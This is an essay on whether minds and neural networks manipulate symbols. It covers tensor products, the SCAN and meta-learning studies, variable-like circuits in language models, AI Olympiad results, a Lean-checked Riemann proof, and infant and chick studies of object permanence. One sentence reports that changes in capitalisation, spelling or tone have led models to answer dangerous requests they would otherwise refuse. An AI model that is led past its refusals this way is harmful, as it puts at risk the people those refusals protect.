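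Suppose that John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). To join John to the lover role, multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (2, 2, 1, 1). The girl as beloved gives (1, −1, 3, −3). The two thoughts then look like this:

| Thought | First pairing | Second pairing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | John as lover: (2, 2, 1, 1) | Girl as beloved: (1, −1, 3, −3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
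| The girl loves John | Girl as lover: (1, 1, 3, 3) | John as beloved: (2, −2, 1, −1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

A network can recover John from (3, 1, 4, −2), even though no single number in it stands for him. The average of the first two numbers is 2 and the average of the last two is 1, so the lover is (2, 1), which is John. Halving the difference within each pair instead recovers the girl. The same calculation works for any filler, so a system that can represent one of the thoughts can represent the other.

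Fodor's side replied that if the network's processes depend on the hidden parts, the network is implementing a symbol system, and if they don't, the parts explain nothing. Smolensky offered a third option, that the patterns of activity obey symbolic rules only approximately, so the mathematics of that activity would describe thinking more accurately than the rules do. Symbolic rules would then be like Newton's laws, very useful but slightly wrong. Choosing this view requires evidence that thinking deviates from the rules.

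### How systematic people are

Some of that evidence comes from people's mistakes. In the 1980s Rumelhart and McClelland pointed to grammatical sentences that hardly anyone can understand, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. They attributed the difficulty of the first kind of sentence to limited memory, and noted that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper.

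Memory limits are a less convincing explanation when people make many mistakes on short problems. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* reports that adults who learn something new may agree with the systematic answer only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In an experiment by the essay's author, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, which are number systems that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They then scored near chance when judging general rules about these groups.

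People's beliefs also interfere with their logical reasoning. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models have the same weakness.

Defenders of symbols can say that people have a systematic ability but use it badly. That may be right, but it makes their view harder to test, because almost any error could then be explained as a failure of memory or attention. On this view, a fair test of a network also has to compare it with people, not with a perfect rule-follower.

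### Commands with a new verb

The best-known test of systematicity in modern networks is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It contains about 21,000 commands, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump" means JUMP, "walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "run left" means a left turn followed by RUN. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. Choosing the test commands in different ways produced very different scores:

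| Commands kept for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of them | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training included only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training included only on its own | 1.2% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

The "jump" result is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction. The networks could carry out "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" on its own, but almost never "jump twice". They did well with "turn left" because their training included the left-turn action in many other commands, such as "run left". Lake and Baroni also found that adding a few dozen combinations with "jump" to the training fixed most of the problem, which again suggests that the networks needed variety that people don't.

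Griffiths and colleagues say that even modern networks often fail to generalize systematically when trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data. A better architecture was therefore not enough by itself, which counts against the idea that the transformer is systematic simply because its attention mechanism resembles looking up an address in memory.

### Practice at combining

In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. Each problem had its own invented language. A word that meant a red circle in one problem might mean "repeat three times" in the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to work them out from a few examples in its input. The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 of these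 problems.

Twenty-five people took a similar test, studying 14 examples and then answering 10 new questions. If "lug" means a blue circle, "wif" means a green circle, "fep" shows the thing before it three times and "kiki" swaps the things on either side of it, then "lug fep kiki wif" should give one green circle followed by three blue ones. People gave the systematic answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. The network also made mistakes like theirs, such as translating word by word in the original order.

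The researchers had included typical human mistakes in the practice problems, which partly explains the close match between the scores. The more important result is that a standard network, with no symbolic component, learned to use new words in new combinations. On SCAN, the same kind of practice reduced the error rate for new combinations with a familiar word to below 1 per cent. But the network got every longer command wrong, so it had learned to put new words into familiar patterns without learning to extend them.

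*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues from such limits that meta-learning produces this ability only in a very narrow setting, and that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. The objection is fair about the small network, whose practice problems closely resembled the test, but it is less persuasive about neural networks in general, because large language models can follow invented rules that nobody designed practice problems for.

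Whether Lake and Baroni built in any rules depends on whether the training data counts. Their network had no more innate symbolic structure than any other transformer. But they wrote the program that generated the invented languages it was trained on, and every one of those languages was systematic, so a nativist can still say that the rules came from people.

### Symbol-like parts inside trained networks

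We can't tell from test scores whether a network that follows a rule has anything like variables inside it. In 2025, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for such variables using the patterns Marcus had played to infants. They gave language models nonsense sequences such as "bim tor bim" and "lek sul lek", followed by "dap fon", and checked whether they continued with "dap". A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights got about 95 per cent right after two complete examples.

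They then traced which parts of the network produced the answer. Their account has three stages:

1. In the early layers, some components compare the items in each sequence and label each one by its role, A or B, whatever the item itself is.
2. In the middle layers, other components use the earlier sequences to predict which role comes next. After "dap fon", they predict A.
3. In the later layers, a third set finds the item that has role A in the current sequence, which is "dap", and copies it to the output.

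This process is very close to binding a value to a variable, working with the variable and then looking up the value. Nobody programmed it, and the researchers found evidence of it in models from several companies. When they altered the activity of the components or disabled some of them, the models' answers changed, which is much stronger support for the account than a correlation would be. But the task is simple, and the models may handle harder reasoning in other ways.

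*Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (McCoy, 2025) reports a direct test of Smolensky's idea. McCoy and his colleagues trained small networks to read digits and write them out as words, either in the same order or in reverse, where 16, 5, 40 becomes "forty five sixteen". The first half of each network turned the digits into a list of numbers, and the second half turned that list into words. The researchers then replaced the list with tensor products built from the digits and their positions. When the positions were described in the right way, the second half still produced the right words almost every time. The networks had learned something very like Smolensky's structure without being designed to.

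Griffiths and colleagues describe a related finding in language models. Researchers gave a model a few examples of words and their opposites and extracted a pattern of activity from it. When they inserted this pattern while the model was processing something else, the model produced the opposite of a new word without any examples. The pattern works like an operation that the model can apply to any word.

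These findings partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn. If trained networks represent roles separately from the things that fill them, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic behaviour needs structured representations. But the networks learned this structure, so the findings are evidence against the further claim that designers have to build in symbol manipulation. Marcus included operations over variables in his list of innate elements, but machines trained on large amounts of text seem not to need them built in.

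### Where language models are still inconsistent

Rewording or reversing a question sometimes affects whether a language model answers correctly, which should not happen if the model manipulates symbols as a computer program does. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parents' names, it correctly named the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. They found the same pattern in models trained on invented facts. A model taught that a fictional person was the composer of a certain piece could not say who composed it when given the title.

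This looks like the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since the model has "A is the child of B" but lacks the reverse. But the models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. They lacked a way to retrieve facts stored in their weights in reverse. People have a milder version of the same problem, and most who can recite the alphabet find it hard to recite backwards.

Another kind of inconsistency comes from the statistics of the training text. Tom McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It decoded 51 per cent when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so a program that followed it would do equally well on both. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate on unlikely sentences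 than on likely ones.

These models are two or more years old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues also mention that changes in capital letters, spelling or tone have led models to answer dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. They describe this behavior as "more piecemeal than systematic". They conclude that a gap in compositionality between networks and people remains, but is smaller than ever before.

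The inconsistencies are evidence about how the network reaches its answers. A system that ran a rule exactly would not be affected by how likely the answer is, but a network that had learned an approximation to the rule might be. The inconsistencies therefore fit Smolensky's picture of approximate rules better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. People's errors fit Smolensky's picture too, but no one has as much trouble as GPT-4 did decoding a cipher just because the message is slightly unusual.

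### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues draw on evidence of this kind to argue that symbols describe the problems people solve, while networks may describe how people solve them. Three of the five, Lake, McCoy and Webb, ran experiments described above, so they are partly judging their own results. Lake had also produced the best-known evidence against networks.

Their main argument challenges the way psychologists used to infer that people have a symbol system. People combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn rules from a few examples, and psychologists thought that only a symbol system could do this. Networks now do all three. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text had. So these abilities don't require a symbol system, and the conclusion that people have one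 needs other support. This reasoning is sound even if networks are poor models of people in other ways.

Even if networks can combine ideas, it doesn't follow that people's minds work like networks. The networks may combine ideas by implementing symbols, as the work on roles and variables suggests, in which case "network" and "symbol system" describe the same procedure. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility and call for a better understanding of how networks produce the behaviour before anyone decides.

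The more serious difficulty is that the networks may get their ability to combine ideas from their training data. Griffiths and colleagues say that modern networks resemble human thinking only when they have trained on data that symbolic systems generated, including ordinary language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. A nativist can reply that language models learned to combine ideas by copying humans, who already could.

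Children learn from symbol users too, so this reply alone doesn't distinguish people from machines. But some people have had little to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in new schools from the late 1970s, developed their own sign language, and younger children made its grammar more systematic than the signing they saw. Some human generation must also have been the first to have language. Whatever those people used to combine ideas, they did not learn it from text.

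This matters little to engineers, who have plenty of text, but it matters for the claim about minds. The success of language models shows that a learner can pick up compositional abilities from a symbol-rich world, but leaves open whether it could develop them without one. A network that invented a systematic code when trained only on video and its own actions would be much stronger evidence for empiricism. So would a group of networks that made an unsystematic language more regular as they passed it on, as the Nicaraguan children did.

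### The case for a language of thought

Some philosophers and psychologists think that symbols are part of the procedure too. Fodor called the view that people think in an inner symbolic code the language of thought hypothesis. In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended it in an article called "The best game in town". They listed six properties of such a code:

- It has separate parts that can change one at a time.
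- A role, such as the one who loves, is independent of whoever fills it.
- It applies predicates to things, as "is red" applies to a ball.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Many different kinds of reasoning can use it.
- Its content can be abstract, going beyond how things look or sound.

A system could have any one of these properties without the others. They argue that the properties turn up together even where nobody would expect language, including in ordinary vision, the reasoning of infants and animals, and the quick judgements adults make without deliberate thought. For example, people remembering pictures often forget a shape's colour but still remember its tilt. This suggests that memory stores the two separately, since a single blended image would fade all at once.

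In some animal experiments, an experimenter hides one treat in a pair of cups and another in a second pair, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a treat, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. An animal that just avoids the empty cup would choose the cup that must contain a treat about a third of the time. Baboons chose it more often than that, as one would expect if they reasoned "this one or that one, and not this one, so that one".

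This kind of evidence is a better response to the objection about training data than any study of language models can be, because baboons have not learned from text. But it doesn't show that they use an operator for "or". An animal could make the same choice without symbols by keeping a rough estimate of how likely each cup is to hold a treat, and raising the estimate for the other cup in a pair when the first proves empty. A network could also have most of the six properties, since Smolensky's tensor products keep roles independent of their fillers and the mechanism that Yang and Webb's group found does much the same.

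Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum therefore have a stronger case that thought has structure than that the structure consists of symbols. Their evidence from animals and infants does make it more likely that some of this structure comes before language. In that case, even if machines can learn to combine ideas from text, people probably didn't acquire the ability that way.

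## What AI mathematics shows about symbol manipulation

If any human activity needs a mind that manipulates symbols, mathematics should. In principle, a mathematician can write any proof as a list of expressions, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Neural networks have become very good at mathematics since 2024, sometimes with help from programs that handle the symbols exactly. Marcus counts this as a success for symbols, while Lampinen counts it as a success for connectionism. To judge between them, we need to know what the network did in each case.

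### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check step by step. These three lines prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2*m) (hb : b = 2*n) : a + b = 2*(m+n) := by
  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line states the theorem that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice (m + n). In the second line, "rw" (for "rewrite") replaces a and b with 2*m and 2*n, so the claim becomes 2*m + 2*n = 2*(m+n). The third line multiplies out the bracket, using a theorem from Lean's library. The two sides are now identical, and Lean accepts the proof. If the first line had claimed that a + b = 2*(m*n), there would have been no sum in the bracket for the third line to multiply out, and Lean would have reported an error.

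Lean works on the form of the expressions, as the program with the chasing rule does, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. But somebody still has to judge whether the first line expresses what mathematicians mean. A person or a program also has to choose the steps. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains a great many theorems that a proof could use next, and choosing among them is the hard part of a long proof.

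### From formal search to ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered a combination of two systems, which it described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. A neural network suggested the next line, Lean reported an error or what remained to prove, and a search like AlphaZero's explored the most promising lines. This design gets around LeCun's objection that logic does not suit neural networks because it is discrete. Backpropagation relies on errors that can shrink gradually, whereas a proof is either valid or invalid. AlphaProof instead used a valid proof as a reward, as AlphaZero uses a win at chess.

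AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic program that deduces facts about a figure. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for example, the model might suggest marking the midpoint of the base. The program can then deduce that the two halves of the triangle match, so the angles are equal. The first AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic program alone solved 14, more than half the full system's total.

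A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a language model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, took the contest in ordinary language.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal languages | The official wording |
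| Reasoning | Mostly in formal languages | In ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the contest's limits |

Google DeepMind (2025) reports the 2024 score, and Quach (2024), in *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*, reports that gold required 29 points that year. The 2025 score comes from VentureBeat. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35.

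Lampinen argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that results improved when DeepMind removed the strict symbolic structure. The two contests alone can't show that, because the problems were different, the second system had a better language model, and the scores differed by only one problem. A fair test would give the same network the same problems with and without Lean. The 2025 result does show that a language model can reach the gold-medal standard without searching for formal proofs.

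### The Jacobian counterexample

School students can solve Olympiad problems, so these scores did not show whether networks could find new mathematics. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that a language model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939.

The conjecture is about maps, which are formulas that send each point to another point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by subtracting y² from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that polynomials can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The new map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so no formula can recover the starting point from the end point alone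 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*).

The counterexample is short enough for a tweet. Somebody had checked it in Lean by the next morning, but a person could have checked it with ordinary algebra. Anthropic has not published how the model found the map. Lampinen says that it was a general-purpose model, not one designed for mathematics, and he thinks it probably wrote equations, or even programs, along the way. He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said the map was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". If Tao is right, a symbolic program that tried one map after another would have had little chance, and the network's ability to narrow the search mattered a great deal.

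### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is about the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

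*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set the direction, to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. One step repeats a construction called a theta lift many times. Claude suggested about √X repetitions for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge said this was the line that would most astonish other mathematicians. He and Claude wrote the Lean version together.

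The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its library certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
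4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no hidden extra assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate checker over the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors.

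The symbolic tool was essential here. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the written proof runs to about 60,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Rubinstein is writing a readable guide, but its 22 November draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A shorter, 76,000-line Lean version followed on 25 November.

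It is less clear how much Lean helped with the discovery. Each error message could have guided the next attempt, and neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has said how often that happened. An earlier case suggests that a model can make a discovery without Lean. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a Claude model that tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, but improved a known result about the share of the zeros that obey it. Anthropic says the model worked with a staff member on a Lean version after making the discovery.

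### Marcus's reading

Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, and he quickly cited the 2024 Olympiad systems as support, though he complained that using human translators was "a kind of cheat". In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) argues that language models cannot check their own work, so they need to be paired with a system that can. DeepMind had already called AlphaGeometry neuro-symbolic, so nobody disputes his description of the two systems as hybrids.

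Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, extend the label "neurosymbolic" to language models that run code. They say companies don't always acknowledge this use of symbolic systems, which leads people to credit the networks with reasoning powers they lack. In a footnote, they set aside whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. The question matters because, if an interpreter counts, nearly every leading AI system is now neurosymbolic.

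In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and credited Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and Mathlib's more than two million lines of mathematics, as well as the network. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not generalize. The comparison is poor in one respect, because Deep Blue's search chose its moves, whereas Lean checked steps that Claude and Alpöge had chosen.

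His point about human guidance holds for this proof but not for AI mathematics in general. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of several hundred results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Marcus's argument is stronger on where such methods will work. A proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is correct with very little compute, and a network can learn from millions of these results. No such checker exists for business plans, for example, which limits what the Riemann proof implies about other subjects. This limit applies equally to neural networks and hybrids.

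### Lampinen's reading

Lampinen thinks that people are naturally good at recognizing patterns and bad at logic, and that they invented written symbols to compensate. He takes the idea from the connectionists of the 1980s. To multiply 37 by 24 on paper, a person recalls that 4 × 7 is 28, writes the 8, carries the 2, and continues until reaching 888. Each step is a familiar pattern, and the intermediate results are on paper. With practice, people can do some of these calculations in their heads, but they still make mistakes.

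On this view, a language model that uses Lean is doing what mathematicians do. Lampinen quotes the mathematician Paul Cohen, who said that productive thinking must "use all the intuitive and informal methods of reasoning at one's disposal", even though mathematicians could eventually write every proof formally. The Jacobian conjecture was notorious for false proofs by experts, which would be surprising if mathematicians' minds ran on exact rules. De Toffoli and Duede, who have little enthusiasm for AI proofs, also describe human proofs as often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

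Lampinen's argument is good evidence that finding proofs is mostly not formal deduction. It is weaker evidence on whether people are born able to manipulate symbols, since someone could have a modest inborn ability and still need paper for anything long. Lampinen also says little here about infants, and Marcus relies on evidence from them.

### The Tower of Hanoi again

Marcus cites another kind of evidence from the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that means-ends analysis solves neatly. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that language models trained to reason could solve small versions but failed completely on larger ones.

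Some of that failure may be due to the length of the solutions. A solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish the three-disk puzzle 99 per cent of the time and the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36 per cent of the time. Few people would make that many moves without a mistake either, but a symbolic planner makes the thousandth move as reliably as the first.

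Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 Tufts University study that compared neural and hybrid systems on a robot version of the puzzle. The neural systems were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The hybrid used a network to recognize things and a symbolic planner to choose the moves.

| | Best neural model | Hybrid with planner |
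|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 34% | 95% |
| Four blocks, a version new to the systems | 0% | 78% |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus points out that it was built for this kind of task, and he would prefer a general system that works out what each task needs. The neural models were robot controllers, so their scores are weak evidence about the language models that do mathematics.

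Language models have since solved much longer versions without a planner. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported an error-free solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a language model the method and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers. The model chose every move, but people wrote the program that divided up the task and counted the votes, so both sides can cite the result as evidence.

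A current model able to run code can more easily write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Lampinen would call this combination a network using a tool, and Belle and Marcus would call it a neurosymbolic system.

### Taking the tools away

Marcus and Lampinen agree on most of the facts. Both accept that networks make mistakes in long, exact calculations, that outside symbol systems catch them, and that a network can in principle learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus wrote in Noema in 2022 that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", and that nobody, as far as he knew, had denied that such learning was possible. But he thought the networks of the time had not done so reliably.

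They disagree about whether a tool is part of the mind that uses it. If Lean belongs to the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, that system was neurosymbolic. If Lean was more like a mathematician's notebook, a network and a man found the proof and used Lean to check it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it constantly. On their view, a child doing long division on paper is a hybrid too. Marcus would then be right about nearly everyone, but his claim would no longer reveal much about what happens inside the head or the network.

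Experiments can measure what a network does alone, though they can't settle where a mind ends. The simplest is to give a current model research problems that are new to it, without an interpreter, a proof checker or any other tool. Lampinen should expect the model to still find good ideas but make more mistakes in long arguments, as a mathematician would without a computer. If Marcus was right in 2024 that language models don't reason, the model should do badly on problems unlike its training examples. The 2025 Olympiad came close to this test, and the result favours Lampinen.

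Belle and Marcus could reply that the network had already learned from symbolic tools during training. Researchers could test whether this mattered by training two copies of a network with equal computing power. One would learn from the results of proof checkers and program interpreters, and the other only from grades that people or other networks gave to written proofs. Both would then be tested without tools. If the second copy fell far behind, symbolic systems would be a source of the ability as well as a check on it. But even the second copy would have read mathematics and code by people who use symbols, so the test could not show what a learner would achieve without symbols.

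If a network did well in both tests, Marcus could still say that it had become a hybrid internally, and the roles and variables that researchers have found in trained networks would give him some support. Belle and Marcus count the ability to substitute one variable or symbol for another as a hallmark of logic, which suggests a way to check. A researcher could take problems that a model solves without tools and replace every familiar symbol and name with an invented one, with definitions. A system that had learned exact rules would do as well as before, while one that had learned good approximations, as Lampinen believes people do, would do somewhat worse, and the drop should be larger for longer proofs.

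## What infants know about objects and what machines can learn from video

The most basic of the ten elements that Marcus wanted built into machines is the concept of an object, a solid thing that continues to exist when nobody can see it. If infants have this concept before they could have learned it, nativists are right about people on at least one point, but machines might still be able to learn it. Engineers have studied whether they can by training networks on video and testing them much as psychologists test infants.

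### Six systems of core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, one of Marcus's main sources, has studied infants for more than forty years. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, argues that children learn quickly because they start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", each dealing with one kind of thing. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes them:

| System | What it represents | Examples |
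|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions in the surroundings | A mountain, a shopping mall |
| Objects | Solid things that move along continuous paths | A car, a grape |
| Number | The approximate size of a set | Twelve dots, twelve syllables |
| Geometry | The shapes of things | A plant, a tool |
| Agents | Beings that act efficiently to reach goals | A person, a hen |
| Social beings | Beings that share experiences and form relationships | The infant's father, a cartoon ball with a face |

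In a preface that the Beijing newspaper 新京报 printed in *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026), Spelke says that the systems for places, objects and number are the best understood of the six, and she presents the other three more tentatively. She calls all six innate because they work the first time an infant meets the things they represent.

On Spelke's account, the systems lie between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously, like eyesight, but they represent properties nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. She likes a suggestion by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system works like the physics simulator in a video game. Such a simulator can predict where a hidden ball will come out, and it can also be run backwards to work out from a ball's movements how heavy the ball must be.

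Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants looked no longer at one object than at two. If the duck and the shoe came from two separate screens with a visible gap between them, infants did look longer at a single object, because one object could not have crossed the gap unseen. Infants this age seem to track objects by their paths and ignore what kind of object each one is. A learner that had worked out what objects are from everything it saw would presumably have noticed that ducks don't turn into shoes, so the infants' failure to use this information is some evidence for a separate object system with its own rules.

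### The rotating screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants had no idea of lasting objects until about nine months. If he covered a toy with a cloth, younger infants made no attempt to get it, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that these infants knew where the toy was but could not yet combine two actions into a plan. They designed a test that required only looking, on the assumption that infants look longer at things that are new or surprising:

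1. An infant on a parent's lap watches a wooden screen, hinged to the floor, swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. This goes on until the infant looks only half as long as at the start, which took about seven trials on average.
2. The experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. The infant can see the box while the screen lies flat, but the screen hides it as it rises.
3. In the "possible" event, the screen rises through 120 degrees, stops when it reaches the box and comes back down.
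4. In the "impossible" event, the screen swings through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, and then comes back to reveal the box standing where it was.

The trick used a one-way mirror and two stages that were identical except that only one had a box. When the screen reached 120 degrees, the experimenters switched the lights, and the infant saw the screen keep rotating on the empty stage.

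The impossible event repeated the movement that had already bored the infants. Infants who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event, because its shorter swing was new. The 21 infants, aged about five and a half months, looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. To test whether infants simply preferred the bigger swing, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 others with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds remember a hidden box and expect it to stop the screen.

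### Whether longer looking means surprise

Infants don't always prefer what is new. If they haven't finished taking something in, they may look longer at what is familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, showed that this could produce the same result without any knowledge of objects. Leaving out the arrival of the box, which was equally new in both events, their model says:

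- looking time at the impossible event = L − C + P
- looking time at the possible event = L + C − P

*L* is the usual looking time, *C* is the effect of a change in the screen's movement, and *P* is the effect of seeing something impossible. The difference in looking time between the two events is 2P − 2C. If infants are surprised by the impossible event and the change in movement has no effect (P = 3 seconds, C = 0), they look at the impossible event six seconds longer. They also look at it six seconds longer if they notice nothing impossible but prefer a familiar movement (P = 0, C = −3 seconds).

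To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues showed 36 infants one of three events until they lost interest, with 12 infants per event, and then showed all of them every event. Looking times depended on what the infants had seen before, not on whether an event was possible. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those with fewer practice trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

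This is a serious objection to the 1985 experiment, though it doesn't explain all the results. A preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared when the box stood to one side, but it appeared there only briefly, among infants who saw the full swing first. The 1985 infants had also watched the swing until they were bored, and infants who have seen an event more are less likely to prefer it.

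Other researchers have tried to measure surprise by the widening of infants' pupils. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, showed 21 infants aged nine to ten months events that broke expectations about actions, number, solidity and whether objects hold together, and found no clear effect. The *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* study found that 18-month-olds expected a hidden object to still be there, but found no sign of this at ten months. A null result from 21 infants is weak evidence that no effect exists, and pupils may be a poor measure of this kind of surprise. But if core knowledge works from birth, one would hope to find it at ten months with more than one method.

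The best reply to these doubts comes from what infants do after being surprised. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or hang in the air without support, then let them play with it. Infants who saw it pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, while those who saw it hang in the air tended to drop it. A general preference for familiar or unfamiliar scenes would not explain why each group tested the rule it had seen broken. However, the infants could have learned those rules by eleven months.

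### Chicks raised in controlled surroundings

Scientists cannot raise a baby without letting it see how objects behave, but they can raise a chick this way. A chick walks soon after hatching and imprints on the first moving thing it sees, following it as though it were its mother. An experimenter can therefore control everything the chick has ever seen, hide the object it follows and watch where the chick goes.

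In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks alone, each with a small object for company. Each chick watched its object disappear and then chose between two screens. One was tilted steeply enough to hide the object, and the other lay too flat. The chicks went to the steeper one. They also chose correctly between screens of different heights and widths, even if they had never been able to touch the object.

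In 2024, Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues raised chicks in chambers with video screens for walls. Some chicks had never seen one object hide another, but they still passed tests of whether they knew that hidden objects continue to exist. Others saw thousands of events in which an object vanished in one place and reappeared in another, and never saw an object behave normally. They behaved just like chicks raised with normal objects.

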